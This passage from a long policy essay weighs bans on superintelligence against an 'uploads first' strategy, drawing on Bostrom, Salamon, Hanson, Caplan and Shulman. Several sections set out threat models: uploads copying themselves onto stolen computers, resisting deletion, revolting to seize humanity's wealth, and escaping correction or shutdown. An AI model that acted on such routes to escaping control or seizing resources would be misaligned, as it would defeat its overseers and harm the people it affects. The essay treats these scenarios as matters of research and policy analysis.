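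Work on flies already shows that once a nervous system has been mapped, running a model of it can be a small step. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) says that the published map of the male fly lets anyone run a model of its whole nervous system at home. The fly model that Eon Systems put in a virtual body cannot form memories, so neither it nor the home model counts as a complete emulation, but the map was the hard part to get. A human emulation would still need thousands of processors, which are much harder to hide than a home computer.

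A prohibitionist who finds this rejoinder convincing has a reason to extend the ban to animals or to mapping, where the loss to science would be large and immediate. An opponent of the ban who uses it has to admit that unrestricted research leads towards human uploads, and so cannot also dismiss them as too remote to regulate.

Baum's idea of restricting particular lines of research later on is a compromise between these positions. Better microscopes are useful throughout biology, and studying fly brains teaches scientists about brains in general. Research on how to predict a whole human brain's behavior from a map of its structure is much more specific to uploading, and a government could restrict that work while leaving the rest alone. That restriction would still have a drawback, since the same knowledge might help doctors work out what a damaged circuit used to do.

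## Banning designed superintelligence while allowing uploads

Baum asked whether society should slow the research that leads to uploads. Other writers would stop or delay designed superintelligence but allow or even encourage uploading. They agree with Agar that minds far more powerful than any human would be dangerous, but they think those with nothing human in them would be the most dangerous. An upload would begin with a person's affections and moral habits, though it might not keep them. Engineers have to program or train values into a designed AI, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

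### Why some people want uploads first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known advocates of prohibiting designed superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international halt. They suggest using the time to make humans more intelligent, so that enhanced people could work on the problems that today's researchers have failed to solve. Uploading and genetic enhancement are two conceivable ways to do this.

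The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long treated uploads as a special case. Its 2013 *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* says that nobody should expect a superintelligent machine to have human-like motives unless it is a whole brain emulation. But the FAQ also lists emulations among the kinds of AI whose eventual goals would be very hard to predict once they started improving themselves. The exception therefore applies much less to a superintelligent upload than to an unmodified one.

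Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman worked out how uploads might make designed AI safer. Salamon's talk on their joint work, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, described emulation as a temporary stage. If human researchers can design an AI with abilities like their own, uploaded researchers can do it faster, so a world with uploads would soon have designed AI too unless somebody stopped the research. Salamon hoped uploads would build it more carefully.

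Her main example is an arms race. The United States had the nuclear bomb four years before its nearest rival. If a country with a four-year lead had uploads running a thousand times as fast as people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures before anybody caught up. At ten times human speed, the same lead would give them 40 years, and at a tenth of human speed, which is possible for the first uploads, less than five months. A rival could also end the lead at once by stealing the software.

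Fast uploads would also experience computers as slow. If an experimental AI took an hour to do something alarming, an upload running at a thousand times human speed would have what felt like about six weeks to notice. It would also have to wait that long for a harmless hour-long experiment to finish. Salamon mentions Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, because computers keep getting better. She suggests that the minimum would stop dropping for uploads, because they would speed up along with the computers. It would keep dropping for everyone else, and somebody would still have to stop biological programmers from building dangerous AI.

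Salamon also argues that people know a lot about managing other people, so governments could choose whom to upload and prepare rules and institutions in advance. She raises the possibility of repeatedly restarting the same person from a saved state, testing each version and placing copies in tightly controlled roles, but she accepts that moral objections might prevent this. Those objections should prevent it, because it is close to what OpenMind does to Emma.

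The idea was popular among people who worried about AI at the time. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level AI. An informal poll of specialists is weak evidence that they were right.

Later writers gave the first uploads more specific jobs. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends choosing an experienced AI researcher who has a healthy brain and is not close enough to the project to feel obliged to it, and asking that person to develop safeguards for humanity. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue that included Sandberg, discusses a proposal to speed up alignment researchers by running them on computers, in the hope that a mind of human origin would be more trustworthy than a language model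 doing the same work. Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes that uploads help police the world's AI projects. Turchin wants this "nanny" to be less than superintelligent, because a superintelligent one would bring back all the control problems it was meant to solve.

These plans would need different laws. Turchin's upload could work under a ban on every kind of superintelligence, but Salamon's researchers might not be able to, because a mind running at a thousand times human speed may already count as superintelligent.

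### Bostrom's doubts about the advantages

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the most detailed objections to the uploads-first strategy. Bostrom co-wrote the roadmap for brain emulation and takes the case for it seriously. The table lists three advantages that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) draws from the book, and his doubts as summarised in *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book.

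| Claimed advantage of emulation | Bostrom's doubts |
|---|---|
| People have long experience of predicting how humans behave | They have much less idea how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can try to design AI so that they understand it |
| An emulation would inherit human values | Keeping those values might take a more faithful copy than doing useful work does, and humans are often not very nice |
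| Emulation needs so much equipment that superintelligence would arrive more slowly | It may not arrive more slowly, and if it does, several competing powers are more likely to get it |

The doubt about fidelity is the most serious. A company could sell the services of an emulation that wrote good software but had lost some of the original person's capacity for guilt or sympathy, and customers might not notice. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, written for The Conversation in the same year as the book, Bostrom thought crude emulation would probably produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before anybody could copy a person accurately. He preferred to enhance human intelligence biologically first, partly through genetic engineering, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of intelligent machines.

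### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Bostrom also expected emulation research to produce neuromorphic AI even earlier. This kind of AI borrows some of the brain's working principles without reproducing any particular brain. Its makers would need only enough knowledge of how the brain learns to get a program working, not a complete scan or a faithful model, and they might not understand why it worked. In a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks it fairly likely that AI would arrive first even if emulation advanced quickly, because programmers could build neuromorphic AI from partial emulations. *The technological landscape* notes that he considered this the least safe of the main routes. Such an AI would lack an upload's human character and be messier than an AI designed from clear principles.

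*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this into an argument against the whole research programme. Its author thinks that a true human upload would be very helpful, and might even prevent a catastrophe caused by designed AI, but that a project that solved 5 to 95 percent of the problems would do harm, because AI companies could use results that fell far short of a person. A very accurate model of how a single neuron changes over days might be enough to suggest a better way for machines to learn. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million, where one neuroscientist wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

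Sandberg and Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation, were less worried. At a workshop described in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation might not help AI research very much. Laboratories might copy a brain without learning how it thinks, just as a person can copy a recording without understanding music.

The current research plan makes that kind of copying unlikely. A brain's structure alone leaves many of a model's settings undetermined, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues would fill the gaps with software trained on small animals. According to the essay, this could also make the result less human, because training finds settings that make the model work, and those may differ from the settings in the original brain. The finished mind might behave like the volunteer for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge as it learned in ways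 that no human does.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that a project to create human uploads would probably be harmful, but defends mapping whole brains. In a discussion under the same essay, he argues that a complete map would reveal little new about how the cortex learns, because scientists have already studied it in thousands of small experiments. The cortex is where he thinks most learning happens. He argues that a map could reveal much more about innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. He says these depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully describe only about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries. Byrnes thinks understanding these drives would help people design AI that cares about others.

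Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. The essay argues for delaying human-level AI as long as possible and for distrusting anyone who offers a small acceleration in exchange for safety, because earlier bargains of that kind turned out badly. Byrnes doubts that any delay will last and would rather use the time to learn how to build AI safely. Both views could support a rule that permits brain mapping and restricts research into how neurons learn. This is close to Baum's idea of restricting particular lines of research, but the concern here is designed AI.

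The essay concedes that neuroscience has so far given AI researchers little. AI advanced quickly anyway, without detailed brain maps, so Bostrom's by-product matters less to the pace of AI today than he expected. It would matter more under the third position, because if governments banned designed superintelligence but allowed emulation, emulation laboratories would be the only places where people could legally assemble both large computers and increasingly capable models of the brain.

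### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom argues that even if the project produced faithful human uploads, humanity would still face a second transition when uploads or humans created designed superintelligence. That transition might be gentler than going straight to designed superintelligence. The uploads would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control it, and the leader in emulation might be able to develop AI with little interference. But the risks of the first transition would add to those of the second. *Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's conclusion that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

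Some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Let D be the chance of catastrophe if designed superintelligence comes first. Let E be the chance of catastrophe when uploads arrive, and S the chance in the second transition if the first goes well. The project might also produce dangerous neuromorphic AI before any upload, with probability n, and in that case the chance of catastrophe is N. Uploads first is then the safer order if

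nN + (1 − n)[E + (1 − E)S] < D

If D is 40 percent, E is 10 percent and S is 20 percent, the total for uploads first is 28 percent with no risk of neuromorphic AI, 12 points lower than D. If N is 60 percent, that advantage disappears once n exceeds 37.5 percent. Even with n at zero, it disappears if S is above about 33 percent. Uploads would therefore have to make the later transition substantially safer, not just postpone it.

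According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who were pessimistic about humans learning to control AI, worried less about neuromorphic AI and a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. He added that people who care mainly about those alive now have a reason to want advanced technology sooner, since it might save those lives.

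### Why an earlier upload might be safer

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. If running one upload took a whole data centre, society would have years to adjust before there were many. With far more powerful computers, the first upload could be copied into a large population within days.

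The hardware estimates in the first section show how much this could matter. One human emulation would need the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest processors that Zanichelli and colleagues considered, so a data centre with 100,000 of them could hold only 11 to 22 emulations. With processors a thousand times as large, the same data centre could hold at least 11,000.

Eckersley and Sandberg were less confident about their other conclusion on the order of research, that it might be safer if laboratories scanned brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. Scans would accumulate in the meantime, and many different people could then become uploads at the same time, which would make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

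The safety of allowing uploads also depends heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and in that case Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research and free software. If computing time is easy to steal, uploads could copy themselves onto other people's machines, and openness might make matters worse. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), Eckersley said that power might then accumulate quickly. A billionaire who wants to run a large organisation has to find capable people and get them to cooperate. An upload could spend the same money on copies that already shared its aims, so a thousand times the resources might bring a thousand times the capacity. He also feared that rival groups of uploads might strike first out of fear of each other, and that competition might favour the uploads that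 were most aggressive or most willing to do nothing but work.

This advice conflicts with Salamon's plan. Her 4,000 years of safety research require a great deal of spare hardware when the first upload works, which is what Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to avoid. Slow computers would make uploads safer for society but much less useful for getting ahead of designed AI.

### Designed AI is already far ahead

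Most of these arguments date from a time when nobody could say which technology would produce superintelligence first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which 46 percent of participants at conferences on human-level AI named emulation among the approaches that might contribute most to it, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors did.

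Designed AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Bradley and Saad wrote in 2025 that progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain was modest by comparison and that such emulations might not be feasible for decades. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Researchers have not yet produced a complete working emulation of a worm. Bostrom's condition that the two technologies should be close together is therefore not met.

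Designed AI already gives companies the speed and numbers that made uploads seem threatening. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One agent would have to run continuously for about a century to work the same number of hours.

A ban on uploading alone would therefore prevent only one kind of electronic mind that exceeds human intelligence, and probably not the first kind to be built, while work on designed AI continued. The ban would still protect Emma and her discarded versions, but a legislator concerned mainly with the gap in power that Agar describes has more reason to start by banning designed AI.

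An equally large problem with the uploads-first strategy is how long the ban on designed superintelligence would have to last. For uploads to arrive first, it would have to last for decades if human emulation is a few decades away, as the Allen Institute suggests, or for a century if the neuroscientists' median estimate of about 2125 is right. Chips would presumably keep improving during the ban unless it restricted them too, so the first upload would arrive in the conditions that Eckersley and Sandberg considered most dangerous.

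AI could shorten the wait for uploads, especially if more capable systems worked out how neurons behave from their shape and wiring. Salamon mentioned that a partly controlled AI might create emulations, which would then design better AI. In 2026 this is the most plausible version of her plan. It requires AI capable enough to solve emulation but not capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody knows whether such a level exists. A strict ban that froze AI at its present abilities would make designed superintelligence less likely but also delay uploads.

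It would be hard to decide which projects the exemption for uploads covered. A mind that AI had reconstructed from a partial scan would be part copy and part design. Companies would also have a strong reason to describe brain-inspired AI as emulation. Byrnes says researchers working on alternatives to language models already present their work as safer, in effect telling pause campaigners that they dislike language models too. The exemption would need a test of how closely a model matched a particular person's brain, but there might be little to compare the model with if the volunteer was dead.

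### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most prominent call for a ban on superintelligence makes no exemption for uploads and does not mention them. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* reads, "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition:

1. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
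2. There must also be "strong public buy-in".

The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, alongside Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) adds another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, as well as Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

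Signature counts for the Statement differ. Its own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's page of open letters showed 134,015 a month earlier. The lower count is the more cautious choice because it comes from the site that collects the signatures, which also shows what the count includes.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argued against the Statement within days of its release. It says a ban would fail, as the institute's 2023 letter did, because profits and military advantage depend on AI. That letter asked for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and more than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies carried on. The article also argues that if Western countries obeyed a ban, China, rogue states and criminals would take the lead, and that only a good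 superintelligence can protect people from a bad one. It says humanity has a duty to create "superintelligent mind children", which would be a reason to oppose even a ban that worked.

The 2023 letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly, and no government did. This is evidence that governments are hard to persuade, but it shows little about what a binding law could achieve once passed. The worry about other countries is harder to answer, because it depends on whether governments could agree on a treaty and check that everyone kept to it. The argument for a good superintelligence depends on the disputed assumption that somebody would know how to make one good. Scientific agreement on how to do that is the Statement's first condition.

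Scientists might not be able to agree that a superintelligence would be safe without studying something very close to one. A ban that lasts until they agree could therefore continue indefinitely, like Bess's deferral, though someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody would accept that.

### Whether the Statement covers an enhanced upload

The Statement demands a ban on superintelligence in a single sentence, which doesn't specify how the superintelligence might be created. Read literally, the ban covers an enhanced upload as fully as a designed machine. An introductory paragraph defines superintelligence as something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but it also describes AI companies that intend to build it within the coming decade, which suggests a narrower reading. The signatories were almost certainly thinking of those companies,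 not of brain emulation.

Under the definition, a single upload running at human speed would be legal, but not one whose designers had greatly improved its memory, reasoning and judgment. An upload that is merely faster than a human is harder to classify. Bostrom calls a mind that does everything a human can, only much faster, a "speed superintelligence". Such an upload would beat everyone in a timed test, but if it were a copy of an average person, it might never find a proof that a great mathematician could. A thousand copies working together are also hard to classify, because the definition does not specify whether it applies to each mind or to the group.

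If the law recognised uploads as human persons, an enhanced upload would be one of "all humans" and could not outperform them all, since it could not outperform itself. A lawyer could therefore argue that the ban did not apply to it. A legislator could close this gap by comparing the upload only with biological humans, but that would write into law the distinction that Hughes calls human-racism.

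The word "controllably" fits uploads badly too. For a designed system, it means people can correct it or switch it off. Controlling an upload that might be a person in this way would require powers that no free society allows over its citizens. If controllability is essential, the Statement's first condition may be harder to meet for an enhanced upload than for a machine that clearly has no moral status.

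Supporters of the third position would have to change the ban's wording, for example by forbidding the development of *designed* superintelligence. That would permit uploads of any power, which Agar would reject. They could instead keep the general ban but exempt uploads up to a stated speed and number of copies. This would let human-speed uploads do research or help police AI, as Turchin proposes, but would give up most of Salamon's lead.

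### Calls to slow down without a ban

During 2026 a milder demand, to slow AI development, spread among politicians and AI companies. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by popular video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". World leaders took up the subject at the United Nations in September. The Future of Life Institute's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the calls for pacing but asked for practical solutions.

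In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let governments block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan would let a company develop superintelligence if it passed each check, whereas the Statement would prohibit development until scientists and the public agreed.

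Delays of a few months would do almost nothing for the uploads-first strategy, which needs decades. They might do more for safety in general, because evaluators could test each model before it helped create a stronger one. But this benefit depends on the evaluators thinking about as fast as anybody who might cause trouble. An upload running at a hundred times human speed would experience 16 to 25 years in 60 to 90 days, enough time to learn and practise a new profession.

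A limit on self-improvement would apply to uploads more easily than a waiting period or a ban on superintelligence. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a reply to a joint statement by heads of state, Brakel (2026) asks for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to create more capable AI. He aimed the demand at AI companies, but the same limit could cover an upload that edited its own mind or designed its successor, without anyone having to decide whether the upload was human, conscious or already superintelligent.

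## Whether uploaded minds would be unfriendly to humans

Limiting uploads' self-improvement is worthwhile only if improved uploads would be dangerous, and most of the case for a ban also assumes they would be. An upload would be unfriendly if its aims or conduct harmed humans. Indifference or a serious mistake could do as much damage as malice.

### What a faithful copy would start with

The best reason for optimism is that a faithful upload starts with a person's attachments and conscience. The uploads-first strategy relies on the same reasoning. Most of the people the upload cares about will be biological humans.

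There is good evidence that a close enough copy of a person's brain would be about as friendly to humans as that person. Brain injuries and drugs can change people's characters, which suggests that character depends on the brain, so a model that reproduced the brain closely enough should reproduce the character too. Most adults live among strangers for decades without seriously harming any of them.

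People live among others who are about as powerful as they are, they need other people's cooperation, and the police can arrest them. The same limits would apply to a single upload running at human speed, so ordinary human decency is a fair guide to how it would behave. It is a much poorer guide to the behaviour of an upload that thinks a thousand times as fast as the people around it and can make a thousand copies of itself.

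### Dangerous people and damaged copies

Some people are already dangerous, and their uploads could be too. Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, warns against assuming that uploads would be aligned with humanity because they have human values, since a person can have all the usual human desires and care very little about anyone else. He points out that if humans were aligned with one another, they would never have needed locks or police, and that Joseph Stalin was not aligned with the people he ruled. By Dearnaley's standard, an aligned mind would have no interests of its own and would want only what was best for others, which is not true of even very good parents.

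Laws restrain people of ordinary ability, but Dearnaley doubts that they would restrain uploads that had greatly increased their intelligence. Even an upload that raised its IQ to 1,000 would be helpless against one with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. He therefore reverses the uploads-first strategy, proposing that researchers first build a superintelligent AI that reliably serves humanity and have it police the uploads. He considers uploading more dangerous than AI if no such system is in place.

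He is right that human values do not make a person safe, and history offers plenty of evidence. But a society does not need to meet his standard, because self-interested people can live together peacefully as long as none of them is too powerful for the rest to restrain. His evidence about power is also thin, consisting of a proverb and the record of dictators, who he concedes may be a biased sample. Nobody knows how a decent person would behave if their abilities increased a thousandfold. His claim that uploading is more dangerous than AI is also conjecture, since an AI might have no conscience.

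Even if the volunteer were a decent person, a flawed copy could be dangerous. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), Robin Hanson expected most early uploads to go mad or try to kill themselves because the models would get details wrong, such as the hormonal control of emotion. Developers would notice failures that severe. A copy that worked but didn't keep the volunteer's values, which is what Bostrom worries about, would be more dangerous. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain still score normally on intelligence tests but lose much of their concern for other people. If an upload changed in this way, the volunteer's family might notice before the engineers did.

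### What speed and numbers add

How much harm a bad upload could do depends on how fast it runs and how many copies it has. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson says uploads would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, an upload would live through about 2.7 years in one calendar day. A thousand copies would do about 2,700 person-years of thinking in a day, as much as an institute with 2,700 staff does in a year.

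A million uploads at human speed would do as much thinking in a day as a smaller number of proportionally faster ones. Hanson expects the hardware to cost about the same, because the cost of running an upload rises in proportion to its speed. Speed matters most when each step of a task depends on the one before. A million people could not write a good novel in a day by dividing up the sentences, but one upload running a thousand times faster than a human could put a year's work into it in under nine hours.

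According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an upload with three years to solve a problem will always beat a human who has only a day. That claim is too strong, because an average person could spend three years missing what an expert would see in an afternoon. A thousand copies of one person would share an education and blind spots, so they would probably have fewer distinct ideas than 2,700 different people.

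Fast thinking would also not be enough to give uploads power. Drug trials, chip manufacturing and elections would take as long as before, and uploads would need money, machines or human allies to act on their plans. They would have the greatest advantage in work that people do entirely on computers, such as finance or breaking into networks. There, a hostile group could find and exploit a weakness before the defenders could respond, unless the defenders had fast uploads or AI of their own.

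### How an upload's values could change

Even an accurate copy of a good person might not stay good. An upload that could edit its own mind would have reasons to do so. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) compares this temptation to an experiment on RNA, a molecule that can carry genes. The biologist Sol Spiegelman gave viral RNA everything it needed to be copied in a test tube. Strands that lost the genes they no longer needed were shorter, so they multiplied faster and took over. Sotala fears that people who discard human traits they no longer need will likewise outcompete those who keep them. An upload might first remove its boredom and later its grief, because both interfered with its work.

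An upload might also change just by living a long time. Hanson suggested that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad in some unknown way or gradually lose the ability to learn. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008, Yudkowsky worries about smart, apparently nice people "all slowly going insane in the same way".

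Evidence about how humans change with age is mildly reassuring. Older people commit fewer crimes than young adults, and in *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects experienced uploads to be more agreeable and trusting too. But no one is known to have lived past 122, and an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a century in just over five weeks. It could soon be older than any human has ever been, and there is no human evidence about how a mind that old would behave.

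Suppose each year of experience carries a 0.1 percent chance of turning a decent mind into a dangerous one. Over 60 years of adult life, the chance is about 6 percent. The fast upload would reach 6 percent in 22 days and 63 percent within a year. The 0.1 percent is invented, but the example shows why annual inspections that might be adequate for an upload running at human speed would be far too rare for a fast one.

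Developers could restore an upload from an earlier backup whenever its values began to change. They would first have to notice the change, and the upload would lose everything it had learned since the backup. If it were a person, it might also regard the procedure as death.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Uploads could push humans aside without changing their own values or wishing anybody harm. Hanson's 1994 essay illustrates this with an uploaded contract lawyer who is deciding whether to allow copies of herself. She agrees as long as a copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. Investors lend the money for each copy's computer, and the copy repays them from its wages.

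Suppose human contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, the hardware for one upload rents for $20,000, and an uploaded lawyer will work for $30,000, including that rent. She and her investors keep adding copies until the growing supply of lawyers drives the wage down to $30,000. Human lawyers who need $50,000 to live on have to leave the profession. If another uploaded lawyer will work for $22,000, his copies then replace hers. Wages can fall this way even if only a few uploads accept such terms, provided that uploads don't agree among themselves to keep wages up.

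*The Age of Em* extends this to the whole economy ("em" is Hanson's word for an emulated person). Once developers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds, Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an upload. In the interview with Klein, he says all humans would have to retire and compares them to horses after cars arrived.

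Humans would live on their investments, since they would own nearly everything when uploads first appeared. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink, but Hanson expects the total to grow so fast that they would still get richer. His working estimate is that the economy would double every month. At that rate it would be 4,096 times as large after a year, so if humans' share had fallen from 100 percent to 1 percent, they would be about 41 times as rich as before.

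The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), calls the growth forecast its "single craziest claim". He argues that planning rules, shortages of materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks would hold back growth, and he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the economy's current growth rate. If growth rose from 3 to 6 percent a year, the economy would take about 12 years to double, and many people could lose their wages long before their investments made up for the loss. Slower growth would also mean fewer new computers for uploads to run on, so wages might fall more gradually.

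People who own no investments would not gain when other people's investments grow in value. Hanson advises everyone to spread their savings widely, and says that governments under pressure should tax uploads and give the money to those who would otherwise lose out, rather than forbid uploading. In a 2006 online debate with Hanson, Hughes wanted much more, including a guaranteed basic income and strong regulation to slow the transition. He thought few people would trust political elites to look after them once their labour was worthless. Hanson answered that only population controls far harsher than China's could keep uploads' wages high. He had also noted in 1994 that a tax on copies would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

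Hughes's argument about humans is stronger than Hanson's. Hanson shows that there could be enough wealth to compensate everybody, but not that anybody would hand it over. Hanson's question about who counts as poor is fair, though, because if uploads were people, it would be hard to defend keeping humans comfortable by taxing millions of uploads who earn subsistence wages.

All of this rests on ordinary economics, and there is good evidence that cheap substitutes for workers reduce those workers' earnings. It also rests on Hanson's assumption that uploads will arrive while designed AI is still less than halfway to human ability. But AI can already do many skilled tasks, so it may cut wages well before uploads exist, and uploads might then struggle to find work. Unemployment is therefore no longer much of a reason to ban uploads in particular.

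### Why Hanson would welcome uploads anyway

Hanson presents his work mainly as a forecast, but he thinks the world he describes would be good on balance. Most uploads would be glad to exist. They would be poor, earning little more than they needed to survive, but they need not suffer hunger, illness or physical exhaustion, and could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. An upload that preferred many poor copies to one rich one would be making the same kind of choice as parents who give up money and free time to have children.

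Like Eckersley and Sandberg, he thinks delay would make matters worse, because better computers would let the first uploads multiply faster. A few dozen early uploads could then fill nearly every job before anyone else had a chance, and the sudden change could cause military and social instability.

Caplan doubts that uploads' lives would be so pleasant. Hanson argues that employers rarely use pain to motivate workers today, so they would rarely use it on uploads. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them, while slave states such as Stalin's readily used pain and the threat of death, even on nuclear scientists. An upload that could not leave its owner's computer would be in the same position as a slave.

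Hanson's judgment also depends on counting a very large number of modest lives as a great benefit. Someone who thinks there is no duty to create happy people will see much less to gain from uploading. They would care mainly about what happens to people who already exist, which depends on whether uploads would let humans keep their property.

### Whether humans could keep their property

Hanson compares humans in an economy run by uploads to retired people today. Workers could band together to rob pensioners but don't, he argues, partly because they depend on the same laws and banks and partly because their own parents may be pensioners. He says short people don't kill all the tall people because they have tall friends and know that another group might be next. Groups that live apart fight more often, so he recommends letting uploads live, work and trade among humans and warns against treating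 them as property.

These observations hold for humans, but the comparison with pensioners has the same weakness as Hughes's comparison with disability, since no upload expects to become biological. Caplan also objects that uploads would run so fast that many generations would pass in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, he says, the chance over that year would be about 40 percent. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. If generations lasted 25 years and uploads ran at 1,000 times human speed, there would be 40 a year, and the chance would be about 18 percent a year, or about 87 percent over ten years. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, but a society whose property laws had survived 40 generations might be more stable than a new one.

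Hanson acknowledges the danger. After debating Caplan in October 2016, he explained in an Econlib comment that he had meant that the chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year was "at most" 30 percent.

In his posts for the debate with Yudkowsky, Shulman describes how a revolt might begin. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice work in a data centre, all specialists in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of a programmer called Bob, who know the new one, will do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and are about to lose it, which would kill them. Every other group of uploads expects to face the same situation eventually. Shulman doubts that they would all accept death without resisting while humans held enormous wealth.

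He also claims that most genocides of the past century involved killing and robbing an unusually prosperous minority. The Armenian genocide and the Holocaust did include theft on a vast scale, but the Nazis also murdered the Roma, most of whom were poor. Still, the historical evidence shows that wealth does not reliably protect a minority, which makes Hanson's comparison with pensioners doubtful.

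Shulman's best point is that humans could not count on keeping their property if uploads refused eviction, but if uploads were so obedient that millions would die on request, whoever commanded them could use them to take over the world. Hanson's partial answer is that an upload could agree, before being copied, that the copy would end when its money ran out. But people often regret agreements, and the Alices would have a very strong reason to regret one that required them to die.

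### Which uploads would multiply

The danger also depends on which people become the most common uploads. Evolution changes human values slowly because people need decades to raise children. Hanson notes that the Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century, yet they are still a tiny part of the population. Uploads could become a large part of the population in months, while the Hutterites would need many centuries.

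For example, suppose that 999 uploads let their copies double every four weeks and one lets hers double every week. By the fourteenth week, her copies outnumber all the others combined. The typical upload now has her values, even though no upload has changed its mind. Hanson forecasts that a shortage of money would stop the most reckless copiers, and that the winners would be capable people who accept low wages and value life "even when life is hard". They would care less about the death of a single copy and would seldom have children.

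Uploaded minds need not be hostile to humans. Hanson thinks employers would choose uploads that are agreeable and conscientious, because such people make better workers. Caplan goes further and argues that owners would copy the most docile, robot-like people they could find, so uploads would be no serious threat to humanity. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says "the entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated". Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that he found no support for the claim that all uploads would be docile slaves.

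Caplan has identified the right question, but docility would protect humans only from the uploads' own ambitions, not their owner's. A million perfectly obedient workers would help a dictator find dissidents as readily as they would help an honest employer design bridges, because they would be the people least likely to refuse an order.

Over a longer period, competition could remove much that makes people worth protecting or copying. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, explores futures in which evolution still produces complex, intelligent life but gradually eliminates every kind of being that humans care about. *Superintelligence* takes the idea further and, as summarised in *Superintelligence 18*, suggests that digital minds might lose their individuality, or even consciousness, if minds without them could earn a wage more efficiently. Biologists have observed selection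 removing unneeded traits many times, but these particular outcomes are conjecture, and nobody knows whether humour or compassion would be a handicap at work.

### Copies that act as one

In Hanson's economy, copies compete with one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that the most successful copies would instead cooperate as closely as the cells of a body. He calls a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims a superorganism.

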